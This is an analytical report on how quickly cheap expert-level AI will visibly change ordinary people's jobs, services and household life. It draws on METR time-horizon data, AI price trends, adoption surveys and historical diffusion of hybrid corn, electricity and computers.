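# When cheap expert-level AI would visibly change ordinary people's lives

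## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do work that only a handful of specialists could do a few years ago. In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove, and they write and repair large programs. The price of using them is also falling fast. Yet most people still go to the same jobs, wait for doctors' appointments and buy much the same things as before. When that will change depends largely on diffusion, the economists' word for the spread of a technology through the people and organisations that could use it.

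Forecasters' answers differ by decades, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how quickly firms reorganise, and partly because they use terms loosely. A person who expects AI to upend life by 2030 may not contradict one who expects life to look familiar in 2076, if the first is thinking about office jobs and the second about kitchens. In this report, a visible change means a change in work, services, goods, prices or use of time that most people would notice without reading about AI.

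### How far the technology has come

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "50% time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an AI agent (a model equipped with tools, which works through a task in many steps) on the same tasks, then fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. For a task that takes humans time *t*, the fitted chance is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

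In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that month that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model from Anthropic had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

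The pace at which time horizons are growing is better established than their current level. Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed at the human times for many of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the numbers with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress, so this uncertainty matters little for a forecast measured in years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, warns about applying the trend to earlier progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty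 for the AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A harder problem is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. METR chose self-contained tasks with results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The human comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project and the people. The tasks also come from a narrow set of fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Results vary even within the tested fields. On tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours,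 the 2025 model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's November update tried to cover some of this less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The newest models are improving on this kind of work too. On the design task, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. But there are too few such tasks to support a trend line.

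Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Faisal reports that Naam puts the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 41 is only about 19 months of delay. Naam's second finding, that the gap has roughly tripled since June, would matter far more, because if that growth continues, the chart is a poor guide to ordinary work at any date. A few months of data from two companies can't show whether it will continue, and Naam discusses the objections that his conversion between scores may be off, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both firms, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.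 OpenAI does concede that its models do worse on the tasks its employees set them than on METR's original ones.

### From an invention to a household

Expert-level AI matches or beats leading human specialists at the work of a given field, so a system can be expert-level at proving theorems but mediocre at choosing which research to pursue. AI is widely available if most people can use it at a price they would pay without much thought. A system that only a laboratory or a large firm can afford doesn't qualify. Many economists expect AI to become a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

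We can't tell from any of these terms whether anybody's life has changed. For that it helps to separate invention, product and diffusion, as the history of the microwave oven shows. The invention came in 1945, when Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, realised that the microwaves from a radar tube could cook food. Raytheon was selling an oven within a couple of years, but it was the size of a refrigerator and went to restaurants and ships. The product that ordinary people would eventually buy, a countertop model for home kitchens, reached American shops in 1967. Diffusion took longer still. About 1% of American households owned a microwave oven at the start of the 1970s, a majority did by the end of the 1980s, and more than 80% did by the late 1990s.

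The microwave took about forty years to reach half of households, counting from Spencer's discovery, or about twenty, counting from the countertop model. People arguing about AI often choose different starting points too, with one side counting from the first laboratory result and the other from the first product a person could buy. The microwave was an easy case because a family only had to plug it in, and nobody needed to retrain, change a law or reorganise an office.

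The microwave also shows why diffusion needs more than one measure. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much of their work or activity they do with it. A family that only reheats coffee in the microwave and one that cooks dinner in it every night both count as adopters. Depth of use can vary even more with AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month and one who has it draft every contract would both answer "yes" to a survey question about whether they use AI.

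For AI, the invention is a model that can do a piece of expert work. The product is something a person can use for that purpose, with a price, a means of access and, in fields like medicine, someone responsible for mistakes. A chat window can follow a new model within days, but a licensed medical service can't. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) build on this distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it. They cite a set of predictions about AI up to 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In their judgement, he was eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society, and they say he conceded this. He is only one forecaster, but his record is a good reason not to infer a date for social change directly from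 METR's chart.

### Lambert's view from a wedding

*When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer the question. Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote it in September after taking a few weeks off work for his wedding. He reports that it would have been easy not to think about AI during that time, though he used it for search and to make a seating chart. In his view, AI had barely affected family, food, transport or entertainment.

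In his account, people's actual encounters with AI are marginal or confusing. People who like AI think of amusing pictures and a better Google search, while those who dislike it think of addictive social media, an acquaintance hooked on a chatbot, or the dispute over data centres. He expects few Americans to care that AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics.

Lambert contrasts this with the goods that the industrial revolutions brought into the home. The first, in the late 18th century, gave people cheaper clothes, cookware and books, along with new ways to earn a living. The second, a century later, brought sewing machines, preserved food, indoor plumbing, photography, better lighting and bicycles. Nearly all of these were physical, and people still use most of them. AI's likely benefits seem to him too indirect by comparison. A patient whose life is saved by a new drug will thank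 the family doctor who prescribed it, and may never learn that AI helped to find it.

He thinks it very likely that the average American's day will look much the same in 50 years, with similar homes, appliances, relationships and vehicles. He expects self-driving cars to keep spreading, but regards them as a separate development from chatbots. He still expects AI to keep improving. He describes the present as the first half-decade of a 50-year process in which improvements compound, and believes today's breakthroughs will look minor beside later ones. He writes that over a full century the effects would become as obvious as those of the industrial revolutions.

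The essay also makes a second forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Lambert holds that for knowledge work, roughly half of the American economy, AI is already as fundamental as electricity or soon will be, given the improvement he expects in agents over the next 18 months. He thinks employment in the technology industry could shrink while its output grows enormously. He worries about a repeat of Engels' pause, the years from about 1790 to 1840 when British output per person grew rapidly but working-class wages stagnated. He fears that a tool that serves an elite while life stagnates for everyone else will provoke a backlash, and that AI could stall as American nuclear power did.

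The wedding is weak evidence, since a few weeks off work in New England are about the worst sample for detecting AI in offices. The comparison of goods is also lopsided, because it sets everything two industrial revolutions produced against a technology that Lambert himself regards as less than five years into its course. The observation that AI has so far put no new object in the home is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check it. His remark about the doctor applies a stricter standard than visible change requires, since people will notice if a fatal disease becomes curable, whether or not they credit an AI company.

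His two forecasts are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of life. Half the economy could reorganise around AI within a few years while homes and vehicles stay as they are. That would still change the life of a clerk who lost a job as a result.

### Three tests

A usable answer therefore needs several dates. The three tests below cover a person's job and pay; services such as health care, schooling and legal help; and goods, prices and free time. "Ordinary people" means people with middle incomes in a rich country who do not work in technology. The thresholds are this report's own conventions, and the outer columns show how far a reasonable person might loosen or tighten them.

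| Test | Looser | Threshold | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and pay | One worker in a hundred meets the condition in the next column | Within five years, and mainly because of AI, one worker in ten has lost a job, changed occupation or seen pay after inflation move by at least a tenth | One worker in two meets it |
| Services | Half of households have asked an AI system about a medical, school or legal matter | In the past year half of households have used an AI service that did not exist before 2023, in place of an appointment, a course or a paid adviser | Half of households get most of their routine help this way |
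| Goods, prices and free time | A quarter of households own a new kind of good that depends on AI | Any one of these, because of AI: half of households own such a good; something that takes a twentieth of household spending halves in price relative to wages; the average adult gains half an hour of free time a day | All three |

One worker in ten is a reasonable threshold for the first test because visible change is defined as change most people would notice, and people notice what happens to their friends. Someone who knows ten workers well has about a 65% chance of knowing at least one who is affected when the share is one in ten, and about a 10% chance when it is one in a hundred. This assumes that the effects are spread evenly. They probably won't be, so some circles would see a great deal and others nothing. The "because of AI" part of the test is hard to establish, since employers have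 many reasons for cutting jobs. The cleanest check is to compare occupations that AI can largely do with similar ones that it can't.

For services, the date depends more on the choice of threshold than on almost any fact about the technology. A household meets the looser threshold by asking a chatbot one question, so some countries may already have reached it. The main threshold requires a service that people trust enough to skip the appointment. In medicine and law, regulators must also allow it.

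The half hour a day in the third test adds up to about 180 hours a year, or four and a half working weeks. Few people would overlook that, and time-use surveys can measure it. With his 50-year forecast, Lambert is in effect predicting that the part of this test about goods will not be met. His fears about wages and employment belong to the first test, and on those he sounds much closer to the people who expect change soon.

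The date given for a visible change can depend heavily on what share of households must use a service before the change counts. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the standard version of that curve, the logistic, going from 25% to 50% of households takes exactly a quarter of the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%, and going from 50% to 90% takes half of that time. Suppose an AI service takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 90%. Someone who sets the threshold at 25% will date the change five years earlier than someone who sets it at 50%, and 15 years earlier than someone who sets it at 90%. If the climb takes six years, those gaps shrink to one and a half years and four and a half years.

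## Measuring how far AI has already spread

To predict when a change will happen using an S-shaped curve, a forecaster has to know where on the curve we are today. For AI in 2026, that depends on what you count. In May, about two thirds of American adults told pollsters they had used a chatbot in the past week. In the same quarter, by workers' own estimates, AI saved about 2% of American working hours. The change looks nearly complete by the first figure, which measures adoption, but barely begun by the second, which is closer to depth of use. Both figures can be right, but a forecast that starts from the wrong one could be off by many years.

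### Price and access

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI is falling. Roodman and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, picked scores on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and calculated the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

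In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Asking ten such questions a day would have cost about $90 a month with o3 and 12 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If that pattern holds, an expert-level ability that only a laboratory can afford at launch shouldn't stay that expensive for long.

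Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall anywhere from about threefold, on one mathematics competition, to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. All of them show prices falling, but they measure the cost of answering exam questions, and that limitation matters more here than the exact rate. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to sign off the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from investors subsidising users. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Customers who always want the newest model also miss the 13-fold saving, because it applies to a level of performance that the newest model has already passed.

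Most AI users pay nothing, and they usually get a worse service than subscribers do. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025. The rest mainly used models far weaker than the best, or faced strict limits when they tried a better one. The paying share had probably been shrinking, because free users were arriving faster than subscribers. As a rough guide to how far a cheap option must lag, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely downloadable models that ran on a home graphics card trailed the leading ones by a year or less.

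If METR's time horizon grows tenfold a year, a model a year behind the best ones can handle tasks only about a tenth as long. The figures on free and downloadable models are from 2025, and companies often change their free offers, so the gap could be wider or narrower in late 2026.

At work, access depends on the employer. In a poll reposted in Human Progress' *Organizational AI adoption increases significantly*, 47% of American employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve productivity, efficiency or quality, up from 41% a quarter earlier. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports a higher figure from a November 2025 survey of senior leaders, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, and 54% at firms that use language models. Allen treats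 this as an upper bound on access, and it is probably a loose one, because a warehouse worker is counted even if only the marketing department has a chatbot.

### Any use and frequent use

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll of American adults conducted in mid-May, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Even among adults without a job, 49% had. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) also reports 65% for May.

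SSRS, a polling company, and Rainie and Anderson both report that weekly use rose from 52% to 65%, but SSRS says the rise took three months, whereas Rainie and Anderson say it has happened since early 2025. *Half of Americans report using AI services* (Ipsos, 2026) found that half of 2,021 adults surveyed in the first week of March had used an AI service in the past week. That fits the three-month rise better than the gradual one.

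The Pew Research Center, another pollster, found that 49% of adults had *ever* used chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Good Morning America. Everyone who used a chatbot last week has used one at some time, so 49% ever and 65% last week can't both be right for the same population at the same date. Ipsos's margin of error, about two percentage points, is far too small to explain a gap of 16. The pollsters may have interviewed people at different times. They also worded their questions differently, and people who read AI summaries above search results may or may not think of that as using a chatbot. It seems safest to say that between just under half and two thirds of American adults used AI weekly by mid-2026, and to distrust any trend that starts with one pollster's figure and ends with another's.

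For the services test, the share of people who use AI instead of paying someone is a better guide than the share who use it weekly. The Census Bureau asked households about this in June 2025. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that over half of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, most often to search for information, but only 4.5% said anyone had used it instead of hiring a person. The services threshold is half of households over a full year, and it also counts replaced appointments and courses, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The survey is also more than a year old, so its figures may be out of date. Still, American households were far below the threshold in mid-2025.

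Frequent use is growing much faster than weekly use. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew's figure for daily users is 24%. The shares are lower at work. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a February Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in which half used AI at work, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

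If near-daily use of AI can more than double in five months, habits can change quickly once people have the tool. But two readings from one polling series are weak evidence of a trend, and people can use AI every day without relying on it for much.

Rainie and Anderson also asked people directly about AI's effect on their daily routine, and 18% said AI already influences it heavily, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought AI would never affect them significantly. Respondents decided for themselves what "heavily" meant, but 18% is close to the share who use AI nearly every day, so perhaps a fifth of American adults would say that AI has changed their daily lives. The three tests require a larger change that is easier to check.

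### From 40% of workers to 52 minutes a week

The most useful numbers on how heavily people use AI come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Because they ask the same people about adoption, hours of use and time saved, the results are easier to combine than figures from different pollsters.

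Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the second quarter of 2026, the latest available, 45.2% said yes, up from about 33% two years earlier (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% had used it for work in the past week and that workers used it during 6.3% of all working hours.

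To measure time savings, the economists ask people who used AI for their job in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) puts the savings at 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 2.17% in the second quarter. Both figures equal about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week.

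The 52 minutes is an average over all workers, and the roughly 60% who didn't use AI that week count as saving nothing. Dividing it by 0.392, the share who did use AI, gives an average saving of a little over two hours per user. The table applies the same calculation to hours of use, assuming users and non-users work equally long weeks.

| In a 40-hour week, April to June 2026 | Average over all workers | Average over those who used AI that week |
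|---|---|---|
| Time spent working with AI | about 2½ hours | about 6½ hours |
| Time saved | 52 minutes | about 2¼ hours |

Workers who use AI do so for less than a day a week, and each hour of work with it replaces about an hour and twenty minutes of work without it. That is a worthwhile convenience, but AI is still far from doing their jobs for them.

The 52-minute figure could be too low or too high. The economists offer respondents brackets that run from less than one extra hour to more than four, so a programmer whose agent did a week's work overnight picks the same top bracket as a colleague who saved five hours. Suppose that 2% of workers save 20 hours a week but are counted as saving five. The true average would then be 18 minutes higher than the published one, or about a third more. As agents improve, more people will reach the top bracket, and more of the time they save will go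 uncounted. On the other hand, workers are guessing. Few have timed themselves doing the same task with and without AI, and FRED Blog, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes, calls the measurements inherently approximate. A worker may also count time "saved" on a report that nobody would have written without AI.

The average has risen by roughly a minute a month since the last quarter of 2024, when it was about 34 minutes. It barely moved between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though the share of workers using AI rose by almost two percentage points. But the average also dipped in the middle of 2025 and then recovered, so one flat quarter is weak evidence that the rise has stopped.

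The test for free time sets a threshold of half an hour a day, or 210 minutes a week, for the average adult. American workers report saving about a quarter of that, and they save it on the job, where the employer has first claim on it and usually fills it with more work.

### What firms say

The Census Bureau surveys firms, and its figures look lower. It contacts American businesses in rotation and gets about 20,000 replies every two weeks. In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. By sector, it was about 40% in information, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

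The Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. Until then it asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" Now it asks about use in any business function, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot now counts, though it may not have before. From Allen's figures, the old question gave a rate of a little under 10% in September 2025. The new one gave 18% by the end of the year. In manufacturing, the reported rate was 159% higher in the new series than in the old.

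The only fair comparison is within the new series, where AI use grew between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees and hardly changed among smaller ones. Use in large firms seems to have tripled in nine months, from under 12% in August 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, though an unknown and probably large part of that rise comes from the new wording. In *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, Wilkins reported that use among firms with more than 250 employees had fallen from nearly 14% in June 2025 to under 12% in August, and saw signs of a major slowdown, but a drop of two points over one summer is weak evidence for one.

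Firm size also explains much of the gap between the Census figures and the tracker. Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. A count of firms therefore mostly describes very small businesses. Weighting firms by their number of employees makes more sense for a forecast about ordinary people's jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper that uses supplementary questions, weights firms this way for November 2025 to January 2026. This raises the share from 18% to 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it reaches 60% to 70%.

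According to the supplement, 52% of firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Of these AI-using firms, 57% use it in three business functions or fewer, and two thirds use it only to augment workers' tasks. Some firms use AI much more heavily than others, and the gap is growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of the company's business customers generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical ones. The ratio was 2.6 in January, according to Capelouto's *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (2026).

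The supplement found that firms whose workers use AI in their tasks employ about 41% of the workforce, but the tracker found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Both figures can be right only if almost everyone at those firms uses AI and almost nobody elsewhere does, which is absurd. Either workers overstate their use or the people who fill in the Census forms miss some of it. The much higher numbers in the executives' survey suggest that the Census forms miss some. Allen offers a likely reason, which is that after years of questions about producing goods and services, respondents may still assume the Bureau is asking only about substantial use. The tracker is the better source for the share of workers who use AI. The Census survey is better for whether businesses have built AI into the way they operate, and most still have not.

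### Other countries

Data for the rest of the world are much rougher. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, reported in February that at least 700 million people, about one in twelve worldwide, use leading AI systems each week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%.

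This gap is at least fivefold, even though much the same chatbots are available, often free, in many of the countries at both ends, so access to better models can't be the main explanation. Differences in internet connections, devices, languages, schooling and jobs are more plausible explanations, and most of these change over years or decades. There is a smaller gap within the United States, where USAFacts found that household use in 2025 rose with income, from about 40% among households with incomes under $25,000 a year. The three tests concern people with middle incomes in rich countries. For anyone else, these figures suggest adding years to the estimated date.

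### What GDP leaves out

Economists use consumer surplus to measure what AI is worth to the people who use it, which counts of users or hours don't show. Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. If you pay $20 a month for a chatbot and would pay up to $60, your monthly surplus is $40. If the company gives you the same chatbot for free, your surplus is $60.

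That $60 doesn't appear on any receipt, so economists estimate it with choice experiments, which they have also used for free services such as search engines and social networks. They offer each user a randomly chosen sum of money to give up the service for a month. They carry out some of the offers to encourage honest answers, so a participant who accepts may lose access and get the cash. The share who accept each amount shows how the value users place on the service varies.

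Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of chatbot users would accept $10 to give up the service for a month, 60% would accept $40 and everyone would accept $100. Then 30% value the month at between nothing and $10, another 30% at between $10 and $40, and the remaining 40% at between $40 and $100. The midpoints of these ranges give an average of $37 a month. The service is free, so all of that is surplus, and across 100 million users it would total about $44 billion a year.

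The method has known problems. People tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The result also depends on what else remains available, because a person who loses ChatGPT can switch to Gemini. To find the value of chatbots in general, the experimenter has to take all of them away. A large total also needn't mean a visible change, since plenty of people would want $37 to give up a convenience that has hardly altered their week.

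Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's size, misses most of this because it adds up what buyers pay for finished goods and services. A free chatbot adds almost nothing to it beyond any advertising. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but they have no price to adjust when a free service gets much better. GDP can even fall when people benefit. If you do your taxes with a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200, GDP drops by $200, at least until you spend the money on something else. According to USAFacts, about 12 million Americans had used AI instead of hiring someone by mid-2025. If each avoided a $100 fee, which is a guess, the missing fees would total $1.2 billion, far too little to notice in an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

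The Nobel prize-winning economist Michael Spence thinks AI could be the biggest economic transformation in history and still barely show up in the statistics, while possibly widening wealth inequality (Khanna, 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). He also thinks people tend to overestimate a revolutionary technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

He is probably right about free services, for the reasons above. But if people use the argument to excuse every disappointing number, no data could show whether a transformation had happened. The argument is also much weaker for jobs and pay, because government surveys would show if one worker in ten lost a job or changed occupation, whatever happened to GDP. More free time and fewer visits to doctors and advisers are easier to overlook, because far fewer people watch the time-use surveys and visit counts that would reveal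 them than watch GDP.

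## Choosing a historical comparison

To estimate when AI will visibly change ordinary people's lives, a forecaster needs to know how much people use it today and how quickly such use tends to rise. Most of the evidence on the rate of increase comes from earlier technologies, which spread at different speeds. Electricity took about forty years from Edison's first power station in New York to reach four in ten American homes. The smartphone took about six years from the first iPhone to reach half of American adults. A forecaster who expects AI to follow either path needs a reason for choosing that comparison.

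### The curve from the cornfields

The usual tool for such comparisons comes from farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn. In Iowa the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Georgia's farmers barely started until the late 1940s. Griliches fitted the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each of 31 states:

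*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *P* is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, the level at which the share stops rising. The slope *b* sets how fast the share climbs, and *a* shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The formula follows from assuming that d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(*K* − *P*)/*K*. Growth is therefore proportional to both the current share and the distance left to the ceiling, so it is fastest halfway up. Iowa had a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%, and Georgia had a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. Going from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes four years with a slope of 1 and eight years with a slope of 0.5.

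*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes most of these differences to how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, which meant many more bushels on good land than on poor land, and farmers on good land switched faster. Georgia started late because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. A southern farmer who planted ordinary seed in 1940 had nothing better to buy. Similarly, when no company sells an AI product that a clinic or school could responsibly use, its failure to adopt AI isn't evidence of resistance.

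The curve leaves out a good deal, and Griliches called it a "summary device", a little more sophisticated than an average. It has no starting date, because it approaches zero without ever reaching it, so he chose the date at which a state reached 10% of its ceiling as the start. He could estimate the ceilings from his data because the switch was nearly over in most states when he wrote.

A forecaster in 2026 can't yet know where AI use will level off. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey found 33% of American workers using generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024 and 45% in mid-2026. If all workers eventually use it, a logistic curve through those two readings passes 80% in 2032. If the ceiling is 60%, because many jobs involve little reading or writing, a different logistic curve fits both readings just as exactly but is almost flat by 2030. More surveys will help, but the two curves will be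 hard to tell apart until growth has clearly begun to slow.

Another difficulty is that technologies stop following a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them, as Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. This makes sense because a home either has electricity or doesn't, but there is no obvious limit to how many things a family can plug in.

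### Electricity in the factory and the home

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a main shaft, which drove every press and loom through belts and gears. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how workers had to keep the coal fires going even if only one machine needed to run. Some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts and belts.

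The economic historian Paul David turned the electrification of American factories into the standard argument for patience about new technology. Edison introduced central stations for electric lighting in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. The share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed one half around 1919. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

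The large gains from electricity came when firms rebuilt their factories. At first many factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged to suit the work, and one department could stop without halting the others. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give two main reasons for the delay. Owners had no good reason to scrap steam-era factories that still worked, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

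For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the rate was more than 5%, and it rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

David also notes that, by simple algebra, a new method's effect on growth peaks after adoption passes the halfway mark. Suppose the method cuts the cost of a product by a fraction *d*, and a share *s* of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − *sd* times what it was, and productivity grows each year by roughly *d* times the rise in *s*, divided by 1 − *sd*. If *s* follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it rises fastest at one half. The divisor keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks a little later. We should therefore expect weak productivity figures early on whether or not the technology will eventually matter a great deal, so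 they are little help in predicting how large its effect will be.

Factory workers had reason to notice a change in the 1920s, because hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. But electric motors don't account for the whole rise. David and Wright link it most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, caused first by the war and then by new laws.

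Homes got electricity on a different timetable. About 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, according to an online summary of David's 1990 article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. Historical figures in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) imply that about four in ten homes had electric service in 1922. By 1930 about two thirds of homes had it, but only around one farm in ten did, and many farm families waited for the federal rural electrification programme that began in 1935.

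At first, wiring a house mostly brought electric light. Fewer than one in ten American homes had an electric refrigerator in 1930, a little under half did in 1940, and about four fifths did in 1950. Asked when electricity changed their lives, a city family would probably have said the 1920s, and a farm family might have said the 1940s. Those dates are forty to sixty years after Edison's first power station opened.

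Even then, it isn't clear that people gained much free time. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines raised standards of cleanliness and shifted onto housewives work that servants, laundries and other relatives used to do. The electric home easily passes the test for new goods but might fail the test that requires an extra half hour a day.

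### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have since called this the productivity paradox, or Solow paradox. According to the figures available to David, American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points slower than from 1950 to 1972.

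Part of David's answer is that computers weren't everywhere yet. They provided about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American factories were electrified at the start of the twentieth century.

The other part is what firms did with the machines. They used many of their personal computers mostly to emulate the cheap terminals of an older mainframe. New software made reports and slides look better, but it hardly changed who did what, and workers lost time learning each new version. The statistics also missed some of the improvements, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at midnight, just as they mostly miss free chatbots now. Economists call the resulting pattern, in which measured productivity falls before it rises,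 the productivity J-curve.

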